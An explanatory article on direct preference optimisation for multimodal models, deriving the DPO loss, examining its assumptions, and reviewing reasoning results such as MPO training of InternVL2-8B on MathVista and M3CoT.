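# Limits of Preference-Based Fine-Tuning for Reasoning in Multimodal Models

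## What is multimodal reasoning, and why train it with preferences?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same input, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers first used it on text-only models and soon afterwards applied it to multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, and sometimes video or sound, as input. Most of these models output text.

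Multimodal reasoning means answering a question about an image in several steps. Some steps involve reading the image, such as finding the height of a bar in a chart. Others involve inference, such as calculating the difference between two bars. A model can make a mistake at either kind of step and still reach the correct answer. Anyone training a model to reason better by marking some responses as better than others has to account for such mistakes.

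### How an image reaches a language model

Most multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the response. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA model, used a simple connector, a single matrix learned during training.

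*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how LLaVA processes an image. LLaVA crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. The encoder computes a vector for each patch, and the connector maps each vector to a "visual token". The language model receives as input the 576 visual tokens followed by the question's text tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

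Newer models compress the image further. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that splits an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and uses a connector to merge each block of four patches into one token. A diagram of 560 by 560 pixels would become 1,600 patches and then 400 tokens, so a small angle label might fill only one or two tokens.

The output is text only. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the row and repeats. If *v* stands for the visual tokens, *x* for the tokens of the question and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the response, the probability of the whole response is a product over its tokens:

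$$p(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid v, x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

DPO works with these whole-response probabilities.

The three-part design still works at a much larger scale. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) attached an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a connector of about 50 million parameters. An alternative, the "native" multimodal model, drops the separate encoder and processes image and text in a single network. Shapourian and colleagues consider it promising but still speculative.

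### One question, worked through

Suppose a diagram shows a triangle ABC. Tick marks on sides AB and AC indicate that they are equal, and a label gives the angle at A as 40°. Side BC continues straight past C to a point D. The task is to find the angle ACD.

The tick marks, the 40° label, and the position of D on the line through B and C have to come from the image. The rest is inference. Equal sides mean equal angles at B and C. The angles of a triangle add up to 180°, so each is (180 − 40) / 2 = 70°. Angle ACD lies next to the 70° angle at C on a straight line, so it is 110°.

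In real test questions the division is often less clear, because the text repeats what the diagram shows. In *MathVerse*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) sorted the text of 2,612 mathematics problems into descriptions of what is plainly visible, properties that take closer looking (such as two lines being parallel) and essential measurements. They then made six versions of each problem, moving information step by step from the text into the diagram. Most of the models they tested relied heavily on the text, and two scored more than five percentage points higher without the diagram. Those models date from early 2024, but the result suggests that a score on "visual" questions may partly reflect how well a model uses the text.

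### Reasoning chains, sound and otherwise

A model can respond to the triangle question with only "110°", which is a direct answer, or it can first write out the intermediate steps, which form a reasoning chain (also called a chain of thought). Since the model generates each token from everything before it, a result written down in step two is available in step five, whether or not it is correct.

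A chain is *sound* if its statements about the image are true and its steps follow. A single *hallucination*, which is a statement about the image that the image does not support, makes a chain unsound. Soundness is easy to confuse with *faithfulness*, which means that the final answer actually depends on the chain.

A second response to the triangle question might read, "The diagram labels the angle at B as 70°. An exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so ACD is 40 + 70 = 110°." The theorem, arithmetic and answer are all correct, but the diagram has no label at B, so the chain contains a hallucination and is unsound.

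The chain may still be faithful. An experimenter could test this by changing the 70° in the chain to 60° and letting the model finish. If the answer changes to 100°, it depended on the chain. Another model might output 110° whatever the chain contains, perhaps because the exercise is common in textbooks. Its chain could be correct in every line and still be unfaithful, so reading the chain alone isn't enough to determine whether it is faithful.

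Models sometimes give correct answers with bad explanations. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a human evaluation of 250 responses by Bard, then Google's chatbot, to mathematical questions about images. Bard gave a correct answer with an entirely wrong explanation in 8.1% of cases, and a correct answer with a partly wrong explanation in another 6.8%. Roughly half of the faulty explanations contained hallucinations. These rates come from a system that is now three years old, but this kind of failure is not specific to that system.

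Writing a chain does not always help, either. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *M3CoT*, tested models first with direct answers and then with an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's GPT-4V rose from 57.0% to 62.6%, and a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA from 27.1% to 39.5%. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters did not benefit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that InternVL2-8B, an open model, did worse with chains, scoring 56.8% on MathVista compared with 58.3% for direct answers. They found the same pattern in most of the open models they compared. This problem led them to preference training.

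### The benchmarks that recur

Four tests appear again and again in work on preference training for multimodal models.

- **MathVista** has 6,141 questions that call for mathematics on charts, geometry diagrams, tables, photographs and other images. Papers often report results on a subset of 1,000 called testmini. The score is the share of correct final answers.
- **M3CoT** has 11,459 questions on science, mathematics and common sense. Its makers removed questions that a model could answer without the image, and the reference solutions average 10.9 steps.
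- **MMHalBench** asks 96 questions about photographs. A language model acts as judge and grades each response for hallucination and informativeness against a reference answer.
- **Object HalBench** asks for detailed descriptions of images and checks the objects mentioned against a list of those present. Its CHAIR score is the percentage of mentioned objects that are absent from the image or, in a second version, the percentage of descriptions with at least one such object. Lower is better.

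The main scores on MathVista and M3CoT depend on answers, and the two hallucination tests check statements about the image. None of the four measures whether one step follows from another. Some other benchmarks try to evaluate the steps. For MathVerse, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 extract and grade the key steps of each solution. *MME-CoT* (2025) evaluates whether each step is logically valid and free of hallucination, and also tests whether writing a chain of thought harms performance on plain perception questions.

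### Where the strongest models stand

In 2023, GPT-4V scored 49.9% on MathVista, compared with 60.3% for people recruited online. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger, and they now struggle more often with reading the image than with drawing inferences from it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It is a Google benchmark of 544 text and image questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning before the answer helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This fits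 the triangle example, because if the model misreads the 40° label, further reasoning from the wrong number will not correct the mistake. However, each original question was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong, so the 73% describes known weak spots rather than everyday use.

Other tests from November 2026 show that models' visual ability is uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also selects questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models answered only 65.6% of them correctly within three tries. On *FlowBench* (2026), however, GPT-6 Astra did better than people on questions about which objects are closer or further left (94.2% correct versus 87.2%), and its lead was larger on questions that involve a distance threshold. This comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

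### Where preference training fits

Developers usually build a multimodal model in stages, starting with an existing image encoder and language model. They first train the connector, with the other two parts frozen, so that the language model can use visual tokens as input. Then they train all the parts together on large amounts of image and text data. For example, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a widely used family of open models from China, lists about 67 billion tokens for the connector stage and roughly two trillion for the joint stages.

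The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good example responses, often long reasoning chains. Preference training or reinforcement learning normally comes last. Qwen3-VL went through SFT, then distillation (learning from the outputs of stronger models), then reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) follows a similar order. Some developers also separate the later stages by skill. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 68.2% to 68.6% on six benchmarks when trained on perception and reasoning one after the other, compared with 66.9% to 67.7% when trained on both at once. This small gain suggests that the two skills respond to somewhat different training.

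### Why pairs?

The argument for training with preferences starts from two weaknesses of SFT. First, SFT shows the model only good responses. It makes the correct solution to the triangle problem more probable, but nothing in the training data marks the invented 70° label as a mistake. A preference pair can include both the correct chain and the one with the invented label, and mark the correct one as preferred.

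The second weakness is that SFT trains the model to predict each token from the earlier tokens of the given solution, but in use the model has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including its errors. Wang and colleagues argue that this mismatch grows with the length of the response, and that it explains why InternVL2-8B did worse with chains than with direct answers. The explanation is plausible, but the two scores do not prove it. SFT can still improve a model substantially when the worked solutions are good. In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 69.2% to 74.8% on MathVista with SFT alone.

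Those solutions took some effort to produce. OpenMMReasoner started from about 103,000 questions, used a model with 235 billion parameters to write up to eight solutions to each, checked the results, and added further mathematical material to reach 874,000 examples. Preference pairs can take less effort because they don't need a stronger teacher or a perfect solution, only one response that is better than the other. This advantage is largest when a program can label the responses automatically, and it disappears when people have to compare them, because checking two long reasoning chains against an image is slow.

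The first multimodal uses of preference training targeted hallucination, where preference pairs are easy to generate automatically. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, generated the chosen response with a sampling method that strengthens the influence of the image, and the rejected response from the same model without the image. For a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the sampling method alone cut the percentage of hallucinated objects in captions by 25%, and adding DPO brought the cut to 28%. They also found that as a caption grows longer, the image has less influence on the next token and hallucinated objects become more frequent. If the same holds for reasoning chains, which they did not measure, long chains are especially prone to hallucination.

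In late 2024, Wang and colleagues observed that existing multimodal preference data dealt mostly with hallucination in natural images, and that training on it did little for general reasoning. They therefore built a set of about three million pairs, most of them from questions with a known answer. For each of these questions, they sampled several solutions from the InternVL2 models and marked those with the correct final answer as chosen and the others as rejected. A label that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome label. Outcome labels take little effort to produce, but under them the triangle solution with the invented 70° label would be chosen, because its final answer is correct.

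## How does direct preference optimisation learn from a pair of responses?

The effect of an outcome label depends on how DPO uses it to change the model's parameters. Roughly, DPO measures how much more or less probable each response has become since training began, and adjusts the model to raise the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this rule from an older, more complicated method, and the derivation already shows several of DPO's limits.

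In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. DPO has the same goal but needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training.

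### From choices to rewards

The derivation assumes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a numerical reward *r*(*x*, *y*). Nobody observes the reward directly, only the choices people make between responses. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the two. It gives the probability that someone prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

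Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of them. DPO relies on this property.

In RLHF, developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)) over the pairs, where *y*_w is the chosen (winning) response and *y*_l is the rejected (losing) one. The DPO loss has the same form but replaces *r* with a different quantity.

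### The best model for a given reward

RLHF does not simply maximise the reward. It looks for a model π that earns a high reward while staying close to the reference model π_ref, the frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the new model could drift towards strange responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or give the same high-scoring response every time.

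This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, the objective is the average over π of *r* − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − *r*/β. The term *r*/β can move inside the logarithm, which becomes log[π / (π_ref exp(*r*/β))]. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not add up to one, so we divide it by their sum, *Z*(*x*). The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, minus log *Z*(*x*). Since *Z*(*x*) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the best model is the rescaled distribution itself:

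$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model therefore shifts the reference probabilities towards responses with a higher reward. Suppose only two responses were possible, with reference probabilities of 20% and 80%, and the first had a reward higher by 1. With β = 1, the probability of the first response would rise to 40%. With β = 0.5 it would rise to 65%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%.

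Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could not easily use it, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

### Why the normalising term cancels

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

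The troublesome sum is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so β log *Z*(*x*) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π* gives the DPO loss:

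$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The *implicit reward* of a response is β log(π_θ/π_ref). The *margin*, *m*, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss for one pair is −log σ(*m*).

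Leaving out *Z*(*x*) loses nothing in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same best model if their difference depends only on the prompt. They also prove that each family of reward functions equivalent in this way contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

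The loss for a pair depends on four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models. The model in training doesn't have to generate anything. In the original experiments, DPO worked well on three text tasks (writing positive continuations of film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and answering single queries) with models of up to six billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. None of the tasks involved images or tested long reasoning chains.

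### A pair with numbers

Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected response is about a twentieth as probable.

The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the margin *m* is 0.5. The modelled preference, the probability that the trained model implicitly gives to the recorded choice, is σ(0.5) = 0.62. The loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. The third row of the table shows this pair, and the other rows show the same pair in other possible states. The last column gives the pair's weight in the next update, σ(−*m*), which is 0.38 in this case.

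| Chosen log-ratio minus rejected log-ratio | Margin (β = 0.1) | Modelled preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The table also shows the effect of β. To reach a margin of 2 with β = 0.1, the log-ratios have to differ by 20, so the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has to rise by a factor of almost 500 million. With β = 0.5, a difference of 4 is enough, which is a factor of about 55. A higher β therefore lets the loss fall with less movement away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

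These factors look extreme because they apply to whole responses. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 1% more probable, the response's log-ratio is about +2.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one would also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, even though the chosen response would be about 150 times less probable than before training.

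### What one training step does

Training follows the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space that changes the loss fastest. For the DPO loss it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each step moves against this gradient. The first term in the inner brackets pushes the probability of the chosen response up, and the second pushes that of the rejected response down. Both terms act on the same parameters, so they can interfere with each other and sometimes make the chosen response less probable.

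The factor σ(−*m*) gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. The pair in the example has a weight of 0.38. If its two log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.62. Once the margin *m* reaches 5, the pair has almost no influence.

This weighting matters because the log-probability of a rejected response can fall without limit, and the weight slows the decline. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On the Reddit summaries, the resulting model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" over and over.

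### One number for the whole response

Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

The loss depends only on the total log-ratio of each response. A total of +2 might come from 200 tokens that each became 1% more probable, or from a single token that rose from 10% to 74% while the others stayed the same. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the total also tends to grow with the length of the response, so the same margin can require very different changes per token in a one-line answer and in a long reasoning chain.

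If a response consists of a reasoning chain *c* followed by an answer *a*, the same rule splits the implicit reward into two parts:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x)}}_{\text{chain}} + \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x, c)}}_{\text{answer, given the chain}}$$

The margin splits in the same way. A margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47 whether it consists of 0.4 from the chains and 0.1 from the answers, or of −0.1 from the chains and 0.6 from the answers. In the second case, the model has moved towards the rejected chain and made up for it in the answers.

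The chain and answer parts cannot always increase by the same amount. If the reference model already gives the correct answer 98% probability after the chosen chain, the answer part of the chosen response can rise by at most 0.1 × log(1/0.98), or about 0.002. Further gains must come from the chosen chain or from the rejected response, whose answer can still become much less probable.

The gradient has the same structure, in that every token in the chosen response gets the same coefficient, β σ(−*m*), which is about 0.038 in the example. The tokens' probabilities still change by different amounts, because a token that is already almost certain can hardly become more probable, but the label does not affect which tokens change most.

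Suppose the triangle solution with the invented 70° label is paired with one that correctly derives the 70° from the equal sides but makes a mistake in the last subtraction and ends with 120°. An outcome label marks the first as chosen because its final answer is correct. The update then pushes up the probability of the invented label, the correct theorem and the correct answer, and pushes down the probability of both the correct reading of the tick marks and the subtraction mistake.

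If both responses begin with the same words, the tokens in this shared opening have the same context and the same gradient in each, so the push to raise their probability in the preferred response exactly cancels the push to lower it in the rejected one. The cancellation ends at the first token that differs. After that, even a sentence that appears in both responses has a different context in each, so the two pushes may not cancel.

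A model trained with DPO may still learn which tokens matter. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DPO as assigning credit to tokens implicitly, and there is some evidence that a model can do this. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on pairs of Reddit summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management, and computed the implicit reward of each token. The altered tokens stood out, while the rest kept similar values.

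A likely explanation is that unsupported details occur more often in rejected summaries, so over many pairs the pushes against them accumulate while the others average out. If so, the same process would discourage wrong reasoning steps only to the extent that they are more common in rejected responses. The paper presents the result as a qualitative observation and calls for a larger study. A short summary with two planted errors is a much easier case than a long geometric argument.

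### Adding the image

For a multimodal model, the image becomes a further condition. With *v* for the visual tokens and *x* now for the question alone, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(v,\,x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid v, x)}\right)\right]$$

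*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives this form as the standard multimodal version and also sets β to 0.1. The derivation is the same, except that the normalising term is now *Z*(*v*, *x*). It cancels because both responses answer the same question about the same image. If the responses belonged to different images, the two terms would generally differ and would not cancel.

The same image appears in all four probabilities, and only the text of the responses varies within a pair. The loss can therefore fall just as well when the model learns a preference that doesn't depend on the image, such as favouring a certain style of answer, as when it learns to check the responses against the image. The sum over tokens also treats "40°", which the model has to read off the diagram, the same way as "therefore", which it doesn't.

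How much DPO can change a model's vision depends on which parameters developers train. Huang and colleagues kept the image encoder and the connector frozen and trained only the language model, so an image produces the same visual tokens before and after training. DPO can change how the language model uses those tokens, but it can't recover a small angle label that the encoder failed to capture.

### What the derivation assumes

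The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same solution assumes several conditions, and most of them are harder to meet when training on a fixed set of pairs.

Preferences have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which requires more than a consistent ranking. Suppose people choose response A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. A's reward must then be 1 higher than B's, and B's 1 higher than C's, so A must lead C by 2 and win 88% of the time. If A beats C only 75% of the time, no set of rewards fits, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this mismatch by adding the log-odds of the preferences around triangles of responses (A over B, B over C, C over A). The sum is zero when the Bradley-Terry model holds. They prove that a larger network cannot remove the resulting error,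 because it comes from describing preferences as differences between rewards.

A different problem arises when one response is always labelled better than another, because the Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the best model then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty that should keep the model near the reference stops working.

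Outcome labels are deterministic, since a program that checks the final answer gives the same result every time. A small number of human labels can also make a preference look certain. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it in about half of cases. In RLHF, the separate reward model usually fits such data imperfectly, which incidentally keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no such model, so developers have to limit the rewards in other ways, such as stopping training early.

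The pairs also have to cover the responses that the model might give. A preference dataset typically contains two responses to a prompt, of the vast number possible, and the loss does not directly constrain the rest. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) construct a case with three possible responses, where the reference model produces only the first two. Suppose the rewards DPO learns for those two are both only 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, each response then gets about 90% of the probability it should have, and the missing 10% goes to the third response, which might be terrible.

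Real language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so the case is idealised, but Song and colleagues found a related effect in practice. They added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on responses that the model wrote during training. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit summaries, the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, so plain DPO had evidently let the model drift too far.

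*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains why the penalty in the original objective doesn't prevent this. It shows that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, in which the penalty applies only to the responses in the dataset. A model can therefore have a low loss even if nothing restrains it on other responses.

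The source of the pairs also matters. In the original method, the reference model writes both responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts it as an advantage that the loss works with pairs from any source, and developers of multimodal models use this flexibility. Wang and colleagues, in *MDPO*, trained two models on 10,000 pairs from a dataset collected from 12 models. Such pairs are convenient, but they may not contain the mistakes that the model in training is most likely to make. Even pairs from the model itself become outdated as training changes it.

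The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, and raising it makes the first response more probable and the second less probable. If most of the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the parameter because the first has the higher reward. This makes the second response, which is the best, less probable and lowers the average reward, even with unlimited and perfectly labelled data. Their proof covers models that stay close to the reference, and one parameter is an extreme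 case, but the example shows that the mix of comparisons in the data can change what DPO learns.

Finally, the proof describes a model at the minimum of the loss, while developers stop after a limited amount of training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that a partial fall in the loss is not generally guaranteed to raise the expected reward. Wills and colleagues prove a more limited guarantee: when the loss is close to the lowest value any predictor could reach, the model has shifted the balance towards the preferred response in nearly as many pairs as possible.

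But direct preference optimisation measures the shift in balance between the two responses relative to the reference model, so the rejected response can remain more probable than the chosen one after training. In the numerical example, training raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by a factor of about 148. If the rejected response was originally 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one, it is still almost seven times as probable after training.

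## Did preference training improve reasoning when it was tried on visual problems?

Multimodal models usually gave more correct answers after preference training, in some cases many more. It is harder to tell whether they also reasoned better, because the main experiments scored only final answers and often combined DPO with other losses.

The fullest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained InternVL2-8B on MMPR, their set of three million preference pairs, using a method they call Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO). The model's score rose from 58.3% to 67.0% on MathVista and from 59.3% to 79.2% on M3CoT, and it gained between 2.8 and 8.2 points on five other reasoning benchmarks. Its MathVista score nearly matched that of the much larger InternVL2-76B (67.5%).

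Both of these gains compare direct answers before training with reasoning chains after it. MathVista accuracy rose from 56.8% to 67.0% with reasoning chains both times, and from 58.3% to 64.5% with direct answers both times. The gain on M3CoT calls for more caution because MMPR includes pairs made from M3CoT's training questions.

### Three million pairs without human comparisons

About 2.5 million of the pairs come from questions with a known answer, mostly in science, mathematics, chart reading and text recognition. The InternVL2 models wrote up to 32 solutions to each question. Wang and colleagues then made at most 15 pairs per question, each matching a correct solution with one that was wrong or had no clear final answer. They left general questions about photographs out of this part because the known answers are often a single word, so a program could mark a correct synonym as wrong.

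The other 750,000 pairs come from open-ended questions, whose answers a program can't check. The chosen response is the model's answer with the image in view. The rejected response starts with the first half of that answer, but the model finishes it without the image.

One example is a question about where a woman in a picture is. The second half of the chosen response describes the style of the bench, while the version finished without the image speculates about what a private garden or a library would look like.

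This method assumes that the text written without the image contains more hallucinations. Nobody checks whether the chosen response is correct. Both responses share their first half, so the model can only learn from differences in the second half.

The method did reduce hallucination. On Object HalBench, it cut the share of InternVL2-8B's image descriptions that mentioned an invented object from 18.4% to 7.6%. A more elaborate method, which splits each response into claims and verifies them one by one, reached 7.3% with the same questions and chosen responses, but needed about 74% more tokens per preference pair.

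### What MPO adds to DPO

Wang and colleagues designed MPO because models trained with plain DPO on large preference datasets sometimes repeated themselves instead of producing a reasonable chain of reasoning. They could not extract a valid answer from 16.4% of the DPO model's responses, compared with 0.3% of the MPO model's.

In one of their examples, the DPO model compares two swimming times correctly and reaches the same answer as the MPO model. It then writes "Step 8", "Step 9", "Step 10" and so on, with nothing after each number, until it hits the length limit.

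MPO adds two losses to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} + 1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

The middle term comes from a method called binary classifier optimisation (BCO). It treats each response separately and pushes the implicit reward of a chosen response above a threshold δ, and that of a rejected response below it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta-\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

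Wang and colleagues describe the BCO term as learning the absolute quality of a response, but it measures rewards against δ, a moving average of earlier rewards. If the implicit rewards of a pair fall from 0.2 and −0.3 to −0.5 and −1.0, the DPO loss stays at 0.47. With δ fixed at zero, the BCO loss would rise from 1.15 to 1.29. But if the rewards of all pairs fall by the same amount, δ falls with them, and the BCO loss returns to 1.15. The term can therefore resist a sudden shared fall better than a slow one.

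The last term is an SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, x)$$

The SFT loss has a weight of 1, but at first it has a weaker effect than the DPO term. Chosen responses average 300 tokens among the pairs with known answers, and at that length the SFT loss pushes up each token's probability with a weight of 1/300, or about 0.003. The DPO term starts with a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 per token and drops below 0.003 only when the margin passes roughly 3. The SFT loss therefore matters most for pairs that the model already ranks correctly, where it keeps the chosen response from losing probability.

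### Plain DPO and its rivals on M3CoT

Wang and colleagues compared training methods by training InternVL2-8B on pairs made from M3CoT's training questions and testing it on other questions from the same benchmark. They tested every model twice, once with direct answers and once with reasoning chains. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the most informative methods.

| Training | Direct answer | With reasoning chain | Difference |
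|---|---|---|---|
| None (InternVL2-8B) | 59.3 | 57.0 | −2.3 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 65.7 | 68.5 | +2.8 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 | −3.1 |
| DPO + SFT loss | 76.4 | 78.9 | +2.5 |
| TR-DPO | 75.9 | 66.8 | −9.1 |
| cDPO | 76.2 | 76.8 | +0.6 |
| cDPO + SFT loss | 71.6 | 74.2 | +2.6 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 | +0.3 |
| BCO + SFT loss | 77.4 | 78.4 | +1.0 |
| DPO + BCO | 77.5 | 78.5 | +1.0 |
| MPO (DPO + BCO + SFT loss) | 77.7 | 79.1 | +1.4 |

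TR-DPO replaces the reference model with a newer copy every few steps, and cDPO allows for the possibility that some labels are wrong.

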